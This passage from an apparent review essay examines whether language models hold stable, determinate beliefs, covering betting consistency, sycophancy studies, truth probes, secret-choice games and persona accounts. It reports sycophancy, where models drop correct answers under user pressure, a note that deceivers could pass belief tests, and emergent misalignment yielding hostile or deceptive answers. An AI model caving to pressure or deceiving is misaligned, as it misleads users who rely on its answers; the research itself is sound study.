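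Yamin and colleagues also checked whether decisions moved in the right direction as the written probability rose. They sorted the cases into five groups by written probability and compared neighbouring groups. In 9 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, whenever decisions differed between neighbouring groups, they clearly moved in the right direction. In one combination, Llama 4 Scout on childhood fever, they clearly moved the wrong way at least once. The results for the other six were compatible with decisions never moving the wrong way, but did not show a clear move in the right direction at every step.

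A model can pass both tests without sincerely reporting its belief, so they can't guarantee an honest report about a diamond in a vault. Passing shows only that some roughly rational agent with the stated belief could have made the same decisions, and Yamin and colleagues note that a sophisticated deceiver could pass too. The tests also don't measure whether a model's probabilities are coherent with each other, so a model that does well on them may still violate the expected-evidence rule that Paleka and colleagues used for forecasts.

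Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, found much larger gaps in seven models. They asked the models for the probability of future events listed on the forecasting site Metaculus, then gave them $100 to bet at the site's odds. A model that states a probability of 0.4 when the site's odds imply 0.25 should bet on "yes", even though it rates the event as unlikely. No model bet in line with its stated probabilities more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet against theirs more often than not.

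Some mismatches could come from small fluctuations. A model that estimates 0.42 when the market probability is 0.454 should bet on "no", but would switch sides if its estimate rose to 0.47 in the betting conversation. Such noise can't explain the GPT models' results, because even completely random bets would be on the wrong side only about half the time. The models weren't betting at random either. When Pal and colleagues changed how the models should value money, which affects the best size of a bet but not the best side, the directions of each model's two sets of bets correlated at around 0.9. GPT-4o had also made perfect bets on a fair coin, so it could do the calculation. Its bets on real events seem to depend on something stable other than its stated probability.

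In a second experiment, models answering trivia questions could use a search tool if they were unsure. They generally searched more often when their confidence was low, but the relationship was only moderate. For Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small, it disappeared under one of the two confidence measures.

A third experiment measured whether models defended confident answers more often than doubtful ones when a user objected. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that confidence perfectly predicts which answers a model defends, GPT-4o mini scored 0.88 and GPT-4o scored 0.84. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.44, well below the 0.76 scored by Gemma 2, which has only 9 billion parameters. Across all the experiments, the average correlation between consistency and task performance was 0.51, which is weak evidence of a trend because the experiments covered so few models.

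Part of the gap depends on how researchers measure confidence. In the third experiment, the three open models' average consistency was 0.41 when Pal and colleagues measured confidence by the probability of the token "T" (for "true"), and 0.61 when they measured it by how often 100 sampled answers agreed. They think it plausible both that the measures are flawed and that the models have no fixed confidence guiding their actions.

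Pal and colleagues' results look much worse for belief than Smolin and Wilder's, but the two studies apply different standards. Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 0.4 and accepts a 2:1 bet only when its credence exceeds 0.5. Pal and colleagues would count its refusal to bet as a contradiction. In Smolin and Wilder's main test, the model could still score well, because the statistical model would fit a betting threshold of 0.5. Their harder test, which takes thresholds from the instructions, is closer to Pal and colleagues' standard, and only the most capable models did well on it. GPT-5.6 Terra is also newer than any model Pal and colleagues tested, so some of the gap may have closed since.

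Even a close match between a model's stated probabilities and its decisions has more than one explanation. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, suggests that a model's reported confidence reflects how committed it is to an answer more than how likely the answer is to be right. Reported confidence could therefore predict what the model does next very well and still be a poor guide to which answers its evidence supports.

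### The model and its instances

A model's weights stay the same from one conversation to the next, but the text it is working from changes. Smolin and Wilder use "instance" to mean the weights together with a particular text. Two instances may reach different conclusions about the same patient because random sampling led them to write different reasoning.

To measure this, they took 30 cases per domain and had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning about each case, without asking for a number. They then asked for a probability five times after each piece, which gave 25 answers per case. About half of the variation among answers to the same case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning, and the rest came from differences between answers that followed the same piece.

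The measure excludes differences between cases, so this doesn't mean that half of a model's belief is random. Suppose that a model's average probability varies between patients with a standard deviation of 0.20, while its answers about one patient vary with a standard deviation of 0.06. Differences between patients would account for about 92% of the total variation, and the choice of reasoning for only about 4%. The actual split depends on the model and the task.

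In a follow-up, Smolin and Wilder asked all 16 questions after each piece of reasoning. Answers given after one piece usually helped predict answers given after another, so instances of the same model tend to have similar beliefs. But predictions were generally better, sometimes substantially, when all the answers followed the same piece of reasoning.

The belief inferred in the main experiment is therefore best understood as the model's typical view of a case, with differences between instances treated as noise. A single written probability reflects the view of one instance. A truth probe applied to a bare statement measures something different, because the model has not yet written any reasoning. These methods can disagree even if each works correctly, so anyone eliciting a belief has to specify whether they mean the model's or a single instance's.

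Smolin and Wilder ran the reasoning experiment on only two models, which is too few to show whether instances agree more as models grow. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) provides some evidence by asking models the same question many times, using questions where neither ambiguity nor indifference could explain a contradiction. Frontier models rarely contradicted themselves, but models that researchers had finetuned on narrow tasks to produce unusual behaviour for study often took incompatible positions on topics such as introspection and AI safety. If the finetuning caused this, agreement between instances can't depend on size alone, because finetuning barely changes a model's size.

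## Stability of answers under context, pressure and repeated reasoning

A belief is stable if it doesn't change in response to text that gives no new evidence about it. A model should still change its answer when it gets new evidence. Suppose a model says that Anne Redpath died in Edinburgh, and the user quotes a death certificate that names London. If the model switches to London, it has updated on evidence. If the user instead replies only "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and the model apologises and says London, it has given way to pressure, because the reply contains no evidence for London.

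A user's objection is some evidence that an answer is wrong, since people object to wrong answers more often than to right ones. If users object to 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, then by Bayes' theorem an objection divides the odds that the answer is right by three. A model with a credence of 0.9 should drop to 0.75 and keep its answer, while a model with a credence of 0.6 should drop to 0.33 and start to doubt it. A rational model would therefore give up answers much more readily when it was less confident in them to begin with.

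### Firm answers and strong pushes

Researchers usually measure sycophancy by how often a model flips from a right answer to a wrong one under pressure from its user. A model's margin is the log of the ratio of the right answer's probability to the wrong answer's, and the push is how far the user's suggestion lowers that margin. The model flips when the push exceeds the margin. A small model with a margin of 1 will flip under a push of 2, while a larger model with a margin of 4 will keep its answer under a push of 3, even though the suggestion moved it further.

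*Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) measured both quantities in 56 open models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. Each question had one right and one plausible wrong option. The study kept only questions where the model preferred the right option, then added a sentence endorsing the wrong one. An endorsement from an expert flipped 55% of answers on average, one from a user who was "very sure" flipped 47%, and one from a user who was "very unsure" flipped 17%. Saying that the user was a professor, without endorsing an answer, flipped fewer than 1%.

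Size explained most of the differences between models in worst-case flip rate, partly through its interaction with post-training. In base models, the margin grew with size, but the same suggestions also shifted larger models slightly more. In post-trained models, the margin grew faster with size, and the suggestions shifted larger models less. Post-training made some small models less robust and most large ones more robust.

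Larger base models therefore resist suggestions because they favor their initial answers by a wider margin, not because suggestions affect them less. The wider margin could reflect firmer beliefs, but it could also appear without any better grasp of the facts if a model's confidence grows faster than its accuracy. It is also uncertain whether suggestions really affect larger base models more, since De Marez and colleagues note that a more confident model's log-odds shift further under the same pressure.

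### What post-training adds

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 model versions from different stages of training. All have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so size can't explain the differences. In one test, a claim about the answer appeared before the question. Every base model's answers shifted towards the claim, and shifted further when it came from a professor than from an unreliable source. Post-trained models ranked the sources in the same order. Giving a professor more weight is at least partly reasonable, since a professor's opinion is better evidence.

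In another test, the user objected after the model had answered. When the user only expressed doubt, base models largely kept their answers, while every post-trained model dropped its answer more often than its base version did, however firmly it had held that answer. When the user named an alternative, most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers about as often as weakly held ones. A model that treated the objection as evidence would give up firmly held answers less often. Yao and colleagues conclude that these models are complying with the user.

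Studies that compare model sizes without separating margin from push have reached different conclusions. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports that larger models hold on to correct answers more reliably when a user states an opinion but are no better at correcting their own mistakes without correct guidance. *Sycophancy under Pressure* (2025) finds no clear relationship with size. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters resisted pressure better than one with 72 billion, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sycophancy was worse on harder questions, which fits the margin account because models hold those answers less firmly.

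How stable a model appears also depends on the kind of pressure. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, ran about 760,000 controlled tests on eleven frontier models. Some objections asserted the opposite answer and others only challenged the model, and the models' rankings under the two kinds were almost unrelated. The choice of objections alone can therefore make one model look more stable than another on a single sycophancy score.

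### Eight models under pushback

*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) tested eight post-trained models on trivia questions. After each answer, the user expressed plain doubt, cited an expert, showed distress or appealed to what other people think, with five wordings of each. The flip rate is the share of initially right answers that became wrong, and the recovery rate is the share of initially wrong answers that became right. The last column shows how well a direction in the model's activations predicted flips.

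| Model | Flip rate | Recovery rate | Flip/recovery | AUROC of direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 17.9% | 3.6% | 5.0 | 0.678 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 31.0% | 7.9% | 3.9 | 0.632 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 23.7% | 13.3% | 1.8 | 0.617 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.3% | 19.4% | 0.9 | 0.778 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 15.1% | 22.9% | 0.7 | 0.720 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 34.6% | 9.7% | 3.6 | 0.569 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.2% | 17.8% | 2.5 | 0.655 |
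| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.9% | 33.3% | 1.0 | 0.710 |

The ratio of flips to recoveries falls steadily in both families, contrary to what Aamir and Bin Adil predicted before collecting data. They conclude that pushback does much more harm than good in small models and is roughly neutral by 7 or 8 billion parameters. But pushback can still lower accuracy when the two rates are equal. If a model gets 70 of 100 questions right and both rates are 20%, it loses 14 right answers and gains 6.

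The recovery rates are also doubtful. A question entered the test only if a simple text match had marked the model's answer as right. Another language model then graded the same answer. For Qwen 7B, 381 questions passed the first check and 345 passed the second. The "initially wrong" answers therefore seem to come from the 36 questions that passed the first check but failed the second. Some apparent recoveries may be right answers that the second grader marked wrong the first time.

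The flip rates are more trustworthy, and they show no common trend. Qwen's rate halves between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, while Llama's is nearly the same at 1 and 8 billion and higher in between. Llama's ratio improves almost entirely because of the recoveries.

### A direction for giving way

Aamir and Bin Adil calculated the direction from activations just before the model's second reply. For questions where the model sometimes kept its answer and sometimes changed it, they subtracted the average activation before it kept its answer from the average before it changed it. They then tested the direction on questions left out of the calculation, having decided in advance that an AUROC below 0.70 was too low to be usable. No model below 7 billion parameters reached 0.70, but all three larger models did.

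This is better described as a direction becoming easier to read than as a new mechanism appearing, because every model except the smallest Qwen had a weak signal that was stronger than in a test with shuffled labels. The increase is abrupt in Qwen and gradual in Llama. The two smaller Llamas are not independent evidence, because Meta made them by cutting down the 8-billion-parameter model. The estimates rest on only 17 to 84 questions per model.

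The wording of the objections may have contributed to the signal. Each question received each kind of objection once, so when a model changed its answer to a question after one objection and kept it after another, the two objections were always of different kinds. A direction could therefore partly distinguish kinds of objection, such as distress and plain doubt. Aamir and Bin Adil checked this by fitting a separate direction for each kind. Within each model, these directions all pointed broadly the same way, so the main direction is unlikely to detect only wording.

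For a causal test, they removed the direction d, scaled to length 1, from every activation x:

x′ = x − (x · d)d

| Model | Change in flip rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −2.1 points | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −4.8 points | −8.3 to −1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.4 points | −2.0 to +4.8 |

In Qwen 7B, the flip rate fell from 17.8% to 13.0%, so the direction contributes to giving way, but about three-quarters of the flips remained. Aamir and Bin Adil argue that only directions with a high AUROC affect behaviour. The evidence for this is thin, because the effects in the two Qwen models differ by only 2.7 points and their intervals overlap widely. They did not run the test on Qwen 14B, which would have been a useful fourth case.

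One of their own earlier results failed to replicate. Using a single sentence for each kind of objection, they had found that distress destabilised Llama 1B much more than plain doubt did, with an odds ratio of 4.0 (the number of questions where only distress caused a flip, divided by the number where only plain doubt did). With five wordings of each kind, the counts were 30 and 35, a ratio of 0.86, which is indistinguishable from no difference, so the earlier result depended on the particular sentences used. The model families do differ at larger sizes. Plain doubt was more effective on Qwen 7B, where 15 questions flipped only under distress and 49 only under plain doubt, a ratio of 0.31. Distress was more effective on Llama 8B, where the counts were 45 and 19, a ratio of 2.37.

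### Measurement problems

Aamir and Bin Adil list five choices that changed their results.

| Choice | Effect |
|---|---|
| Using 16-bit instead of 32-bit arithmetic | About one verdict in ten changed |
| Counting a withdrawn answer as a flip | Reversed the comparison of distress and plain doubt in Qwen 1.5B |
| Leaving out an explicit request to reconsider | Models disputed the premise instead, for example by saying that they have no friends; such replies made up 50 to 99% of apparent withdrawals |
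| Using software that can edit activations | Llama 8B got stuck repeating itself in 13% of conversations, against under 1% with ordinary software |
| Using a significance threshold that assumes well-behaved noise when scanning hundreds of attention heads | Rejected signals that a more suitable test accepted |

The effect of arithmetic precision matters most for questions about belief, because rounding a model's numbers differently gives it no evidence about trivia. Yet the number of verdicts that changed was about as large as some of the differences between models in the flip-rate table. Some of the changes may come from the grader, which disagreed with a human on 19% of a sample.

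### Context and truth probes

Context can also change the score a truth probe computes from a model's activations. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) gave models a premise, such as "Four children are playing in some water", and then a hypothesis, "The children are wet". A probe should score the hypothesis higher after that premise, because the premise is evidence for it. The probe would then be estimating the probability of the hypothesis given the premise.

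An unrelated premise should not change a probe's score. Schouten and colleagues measured this error by dividing the change in score caused by irrelevant text by the change caused by the real premise. If the real premise raises the score from 0.50 to 0.78 and a string of random letters raises it to 0.64, the error is 0.5. For probes trained without premises, the error was often close to 1, meaning that irrelevant text moved the score about as far as the real premise did. Training the probes on examples with premises roughly halved the error in many cases, which suggests that it came partly from the probes.

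The errors were not consistently lower in Llama 2 13B than in Llama 2 7B. For the most accurate logistic-regression probes trained without premises, the error from random letters was higher in the 13B model on science questions (1.80 versus 1.04) but lower on descriptions of pictures (0.53 versus 0.99).

The correct output for a probe is less obvious when the text denies a true premise, for example by calling "New York is located in the northern hemisphere" incorrect. A model could coherently either accept the denial for the sake of argument or rely on what it learned in training. Schouten and colleagues found that instruction tuning moved the later layers of OLMo 7B towards treating the text as true. A probe might then show that the model has followed the user's assumption, even if the model would reject that assumption in another conversation.

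When Schouten and colleagues moved a premise's activations along the truth direction in Llama 2 13B, the hypothesis's score changed as logic would require, by up to about ten percentage points. The shifts are therefore not just a by-product of the probe.

### Keeping a secret choice

A model's answer can also change when nobody challenges it. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), models played a version of twenty questions. The model secretly picks one of ten numbers or things, then answers yes-or-no questions about it. After each answer, the researchers asked in a separate copy of the conversation which item the model had picked.

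The table shows the percentage of games with an external inconsistency and the percentage of turns with an implicit inconsistency. An external inconsistency is a contradiction among the model's answers, such as saying that the number is below 50 and later that it is above 60. An implicit inconsistency is a change in the model's secret choice, even if its answers don't contradict each other.

| Model | Numbers: choice changed | Numbers: contradiction | Things: choice changed | Things: contradiction |
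|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 0% | 23% | 0% |
| Seed 1.6 | 17% | 43% | 11% | 0% |
| Seed 1.6, reasoning | 29% | 0% | 11% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 38% | 81% | 38% | 41% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, reasoning | 54% | 29% | 27% | 7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 0% | 12% | 3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | 71% | 0% | 33% | 2% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 37% | 100% | not tested | not tested |

Models changed their choice at least once in almost every game. Reasoning often reduced contradictions but had no consistent effect on changes of choice. Luo and colleagues tested each model family at only one size, so their results provide no direct evidence about scale.

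The researchers interpret the changes as a lack of stable internal beliefs, but a lack of memory explains them at least as well. The text of the game never states the choice, and the models kept to their choice when the researchers included it in the text. A model could in principle encode a choice in its activations for the opening instructions and read it back later, but training on ordinary text does little to encourage this. A fact such as whether Redpath died in Edinburgh is different, because training can store it in the weights, which are the same in every conversation.

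A model without a stored choice can still play without contradicting itself. Suppose the numbers are 12, 35, 60 and 81, and the model names 12 when first asked. If it later says the number is above 50, it can name 60 next time, which fits all its answers. GPT-4o behaved much like this, changing its number on 43% of turns but never contradicting itself.

A training experiment also suggests that the choice a model named did not determine its answers. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 14B to keep naming the same number. The model then changed its number in 14% of turns, down from 37%, but still contradicted itself in every game. Training with a different objective reduced contradictions to 14% of games, but the model still changed its number in 32% of turns.

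### Random errors on hard questions

If a model has a false belief, it should make the same mistake each time it answers. Hägele and colleagues built their measure of random error on this idea. They ask each question at least 30 times and split the error into bias, which is the error of the average answer, and variance, which is the scatter around that average:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = total variance / total error

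Error-incoherence is the fraction of a model's error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, when every mistake is systematic, to 1, when every mistake is random. Suppose a model picks the right one of two options in 70% of attempts, and a researcher scores each attempt by its squared distance from the truth. The bias term is 0.18 and the variance is 0.42, so error-incoherence is 0.42/0.60, or 0.7.

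Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence (the share of error due to variance rather than bias) on easy questions, but not on the hardest ones. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence rose with scale in Gemma 3, but not in Llama 3 on MMLU. Bias on hard questions fell faster than variance as models grew, so variance made up a larger share of a smaller error. A rise in error-incoherence therefore doesn't mean that larger models gave more variable answers to those questions.

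Higher accuracy alone may explain part of the rise. For questions with two options scored as above, error-incoherence equals A × W, where A is accuracy and W is the share of the variation in correctness that occurs between attempts at the same question. If A rises from 0.3 to 0.6 while W falls from 0.8 to 0.5, error-incoherence rises from 0.24 to 0.30 even though the model has become more consistent. With four options the formula differs, but higher accuracy can have a similar effect. Accuracy rose fastest on the hardest questions, so the rise in error-incoherence there is weak evidence of growing instability. The fall on easy questions is stronger evidence of growing stability, because it occurred despite rising accuracy.

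Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did. Models tend to reason longer on harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer reasoning than usual were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their errors were much more random. However, a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model tested except Claude Sonnet 4.

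Averaging also makes answers more stable. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's attempts, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, while the bias stayed the same. Some instability is therefore noise around a steady average, which may still be wrong. Other answers are close to random. In an example chosen for its high variance, Claude Sonnet 4 was asked about being disconnected and switched between two answers on almost every attempt.

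### Why a large model still changes its answer

Scale seems mainly to remove the instability that comes from a weak preference for the right answer. It does less to prevent models from giving in to pressure, which depends heavily on post-training and can overturn even firmly held answers. Huang and Zhang found that objections had several times more effect when a frontier model was nearly undecided, but about half of the most affected cases were questions on which the models were certain.

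As models grow, a flip may therefore become weaker evidence that a belief was missing. A model might have a credence of 0.95 in Edinburgh and still answer London to agree with a user. Researchers could check by asking the model, after it changes its answer, which country Redpath died in or which bets it would accept. If these other answers still fit Edinburgh, the model has changed what it says but not its belief. If they all fit London instead, the objection has changed the belief, at least for that conversation. Running this test across a family of models would show whether scale makes beliefs more stable or only changes why models abandon their answers.

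## Whether rising consistency amounts to determinate belief

Several kinds of consistency improve with scale, but it takes an argument to get from there to the claim that larger models have determinate beliefs. The argument has four premises:

1. Consistency and transfer rise with scale.
2. The rise is not just a result of higher accuracy or better instruction-following.
3. The rise continues until one assignment of beliefs clearly fits the model best.
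4. Having determinate beliefs consists in there being such an assignment.

If all four are true, large enough models have determinate beliefs. Experiments can test the first three, but the fourth is a philosophical claim about what belief is. The trend matters only as evidence that a clear best fit exists or will exist, because consistency could rise without ever producing one. The argument can also hold for only some questions. A model might have a determinate belief that Paris is in France but none about where Anne Redpath died.

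### Is there a rise, and what causes it?

Different forms of consistency don't rise together as models get larger. Imran and colleagues found that belief updates became more coherent with size in all five model families they tested. But transfer across negation depended on a model's generation as well as its size, and the rate at which models gave up right answers under pushback showed no common trend. Someone defending the claim that consistency rises with scale can reply that what matters is general capability, however a developer achieves it. This is reasonable, but we can then no longer use the argument to predict what adding parameters alone will do.

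A more serious problem is that higher accuracy produces agreement by itself. On school-level word problems, the larger Qwen3 models contradicted themselves about as often as their accuracy would predict. A better test is whether a model gets the same cases wrong when its belief is measured in two ways. Suppose a model misjudges 10% of patients when it writes a probability and 10% when it decides whom to screen. If the errors are independent, it will get about 1% of patients wrong both times. If both answers come from one belief, the figure will be close to 10%. Errors would also coincide because some patients are harder to judge than others, so researchers would have to compare patients of similar difficulty. No study covered so far reports this comparison for a series of model sizes.

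Instruction-following is a weaker alternative explanation because it doesn't explain why the strongest models in Smolin and Wilder's study gave similar probabilities in separate conversations. That similarity is decent evidence of something more than accuracy and instruction-following, but it comes from yes-or-no questions.

### Many speakers in one model

The way models learn gives a reason to doubt that even a real rise in consistency will lead to a single best assignment of beliefs. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) describes the training text as the work of many writers, each with their own beliefs and desires. The collection isn't coherent, although a single document usually is. A model trained on all of it starts with no commitment to any one set of beliefs, and the context determines what sort of author it imitates.

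In probabilities, the model's prediction is a weighted average over possible writers:

P(answer | context) = sum over writers of P(writer | context) × P(answer | writer)

Take the claim that most people benefit from a daily multivitamin. Suppose that 70% of the relevant text comes from enthusiasts, who endorse the claim 95% of the time, and 30% from sceptics, who endorse it 10% of the time. With no other context, the right predicted probability of endorsement is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.10, or about 0.70. If the prompt opens with a sentence that sceptics are nine times as likely to write, the enthusiasts' share falls to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 9), or about 0.21, and the predicted probability falls to 0.275.

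A small model that can't tell the two groups apart will predict 0.70 both times, which makes it perfectly consistent. The larger model predicts the text better but is less consistent. Scale would make the model represent each group more accurately without merging them, so what looks like a belief would be a tendency to respond a certain way in a certain context.

This account also fits some of the evidence for the emergence hypothesis. Imran and colleagues' test asked about an imaginary speaker's favourite author, and a model that had become better at imitating speakers would also do better on it. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) offers a related picture, in which the model is a simulator that generates a set of characters in superposition, with several remaining possible at once.

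A model trained to predict what speakers say may still represent more than the speakers. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein, the philosophers who tested truth probes on LLaMA 30B, warn against inferring how a system works from what it was trained to do. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but humans still track the truth about many things because doing so helps them survive and reproduce.

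Tracking the truth probably helps a language model to predict text, too. Vitamin enthusiasts and sceptics still agree about Paris, arithmetic and the boiling point of water, and storing these shared facts once takes less capacity than storing them separately for every writer. A good model of the world makes even a mistaken writer easier to predict, because most of what they write is still true. This is a strong reason to expect a shared representation of uncontroversial facts, but a much weaker reason to expect a settled view on vitamins. To predict what people write about vitamins, the model has to represent both opinions, and choosing between them would help little.

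### What post-training does to the speakers

Post-training may select which character a model plays. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes the persona selection model, a proposal by Marks, Lindsey and Olah. On this proposal, a base model learns to play many characters, and post-training shifts most of the weight onto one of them, the helpful assistant. In the formula above, the assistant's share would then be close to 1 in almost every context. If that share is always at least 0.98 and the assistant always gives the same answer, a change of context can move the prediction by at most 0.02.

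The assistant doesn't always give the same answer. Yao and colleagues found that post-trained models dropped their answers more readily than base models when a user merely expressed doubt. A model can keep the same character and still have unstable opinions if that character tends to agree with people.

There is, though, good evidence that characters organise a model's answers. Beckmann and Butlin review work on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task changes a model's behaviour much more widely. In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 pieces of insecure code. The trained model gave hostile or deceptive answers to half of a set of unrelated questions, while versions trained on secure code gave none. If each answer came from a separate habit, training on code should not have changed the answers to unrelated questions. The result also means that a character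 with very different views was still available in the weights after post-training.

Similarly, *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) tests an idea from Beck's cognitive therapy, that one core belief shows up at several levels of thought and behaviour. A person who thinks she is incompetent, for example, might panic over a small mistake and avoid applying for jobs. After training on the immediate reactions that stem from one core belief, ten language models from three families shifted their choices towards that belief at every other level the study measured. Higher accuracy probably doesn't explain the shift, since the models learned from reactions rather than new facts. However, because the training instilled the belief, the result shows only that a model can connect many answers to one belief. It doesn't show that models have done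 so for questions nobody has trained them on.

Whether scale reduces the number of characters is unclear. Beckmann and Butlin cite a study by Lu and colleagues that had three models play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, and measured how many directions in activation space accounted for 70% of the differences. It took 4 directions for Gemma 2 27B, 8 for Qwen 3 32B and 19 for Llama 3.3 70B. Three models from different makers can't establish a trend, but these figures provide no evidence that larger models have a simpler set of characters.

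It therefore seems likely that there is a clear best assignment for facts on which nearly all writers agree, at least in an assistant's ordinary conversations. We can only guess whether there is one for disputed claims.

### Predicting behaviour or finding a representation

If one assignment does fit best, interpretationists think that is all it takes to have beliefs. Smolin and Wilder quote the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, who define a system as having certain beliefs and desires exactly when the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. On this view, patterns in behaviour are enough, and a belief needs no particular counterpart inside the system, as Lederman and Mahowald (2024) note in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*.

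Herrmann and Levinstein instead study a language model's internal representations. They think that behaviour alone is a poor guide to a model's beliefs, partly because the usual ways of eliciting beliefs don't work on it. Economists can pay a person for accurate forecasts, but a model can't receive money and may not be motivated by it. They propose four standards for a belief-like representation, each of which a model can meet to varying degrees.

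| Standard | What it requires | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right where the model should know the answer | It marks "Paris is in Poland" as true |
| Coherence | It obeys logic and probability, survives rewording and covers combinations of claims | It marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true and "the dog is to the left of the cup" as false |
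| Uniformity | One method of reading it works across subjects | It points one way for cities and the opposite way for sums |
| Use | The model relies on it to decide what to write | Altering it has no effect on the model's answers |

To test whether a model uses a representation to make decisions, a researcher might ask it whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain, then shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model switches from the umbrella to the newspaper, it was probably relying on that representation.

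A model can meet the interpretationist's criteria for belief and still fail these standards. For example, a model's activations could contain two numbers, one that is positive for true statements about cities and negative for false ones, and another that is negative for true statements about sums and positive for false ones. If later layers used the right number for each subject, the model would answer every question and take every bet just as an agent with one set of beliefs would. An interpretationist would say that it has those beliefs. But a probe trained on cities would read only the first number, which carries no information about whether a sum is correct, so its AUROC on sums would be 0.5 and the model would fail on uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein would grant that the model has beliefs in some sense, but not that it has a single belief-like representation.

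Conversely, a model might have an accurate, coherent and uniform representation of truth and use it for every answer, but give true answers when a prompt ends in a full stop and false ones when it doesn't. No sensible set of beliefs and desires would predict this pattern of answers.

The first example also shows an oddity in the uniformity standard. Herrmann and Levinstein say that what counts as uniform depends on the available methods, so a piecemeal model could pass if researchers had a better theory of where to look. If having a belief just meant meeting this standard, a model could acquire a belief because somebody invented a better probe. Herrmann and Levinstein don't claim that this is what having a belief means. They intend their standards to be useful to people who study models, but the standards can't replace the philosophical premise about what belief is.

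In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita argues that interpretationism has the opposite fault of ascribing mental states too freely to artificial systems. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, gives the example of ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that turned a user's statements into questions. One could interpret it as wanting to know more about the user. An interpretationist can answer that a short list of rules predicts ELIZA's behavior better than ascribing a desire to it does. Nobody has such a list for a large language model, so the comparison is less damaging than it looks, though the lack of a list reflects the limits of researchers' knowledge as well as the nature of the models.

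A deeper objection is that the best-fitting assignment might describe something other than belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that a state can carry information about the world without being a belief, and that beliefs are distinguished by particular standards of correctness. A belief about vitamins is correct only if it matches the facts, whereas a model's representation of what a sceptic would write about vitamins is correct if it matches the sceptic, even if the sceptic is wrong. Training on text rewards matching what people write, while reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers rewards matching the facts. Such reinforcement learning may be a better reason than size to expect recent models to have beliefs, at least in mathematics and programming.

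Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, hold that belief requires both internal representations and robust dispositions to act. This is the safest form of the premise and the hardest for a model to satisfy. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, sets aside whether models have real beliefs and speaks of quasi-beliefs, which a system has if its behaviour is interpretable in the right way. Someone who rejects interpretationism can accept the whole argument with "quasi-belief" in place of "belief", and the difference hardly matters for predicting what a model will do.

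### The comparison with people

People are also inconsistent: they answer differently when a question is reframed, and their probabilities break the rules of probability. Smolin and Wilder point out that people share the failures critics find in language models, and Herrmann and Levinstein say that humans are only coherent enough for talk of belief to be useful. If a woman says that rain is 60% likely but turns down a 2:1 bet on it, we would still say she has an opinion about the weather.

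So inconsistency alone can't show that models lack beliefs, or it would show the same about people. The comparison with people makes it easier to credit models with beliefs, but not with determinate ones, because human belief may be partly indeterminate too. The woman's words and actions clearly don't fit a credence of 0.05, but they might fit 0.55 and 0.65 equally well, with no further fact about which is right.

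This kind of indeterminacy is mild, and a model could have it too without harm. If every reasonable reading of a model gives it a credence between 0.85 and 0.95 that Redpath died in Edinburgh, the model believes that he did. But comparing the model with a person who is vague about rain doesn't help if one reading gives 0.9 and an equally good one gives 0.1.

We also have far more evidence of what a person believes. She acts on her beliefs about rain by carrying an umbrella or cancelling a picnic. She is the same person the next day, and her views seldom reverse because a stranger has asked her to play a role. She can also check whether it is raining by looking out of the window. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* was wary of ascribing beliefs to simple chatbots for a reason like this last one, and accepted that talk of belief becomes more literal as systems gain ways to consult the outside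 world. Many assistants can now search the web and run code, so this objection is somewhat weaker than it was in 2024. But a model that looks things up may be consistent because its source is, as Hagström and colleagues' results with retrieved passages suggest.

### Who would hold the belief

If a model says "Edinburgh" in one conversation and "London" in another, it matters whether one believer has contradicted itself or two believers disagree. Chalmers considers several candidates for what a user is talking to. Beckmann and Butlin give further arguments for two of these candidates, both based on personas, which are stable characters with their own values and traits.

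| Candidate | What it is | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The weights and architecture | It behaves very differently in different conversations |
| Physical instance | The hardware that runs the model | One conversation can move between data centres, and one chip can serve many conversations |
| Virtual instance | The model as it runs in one conversation | Its character can change partway through |
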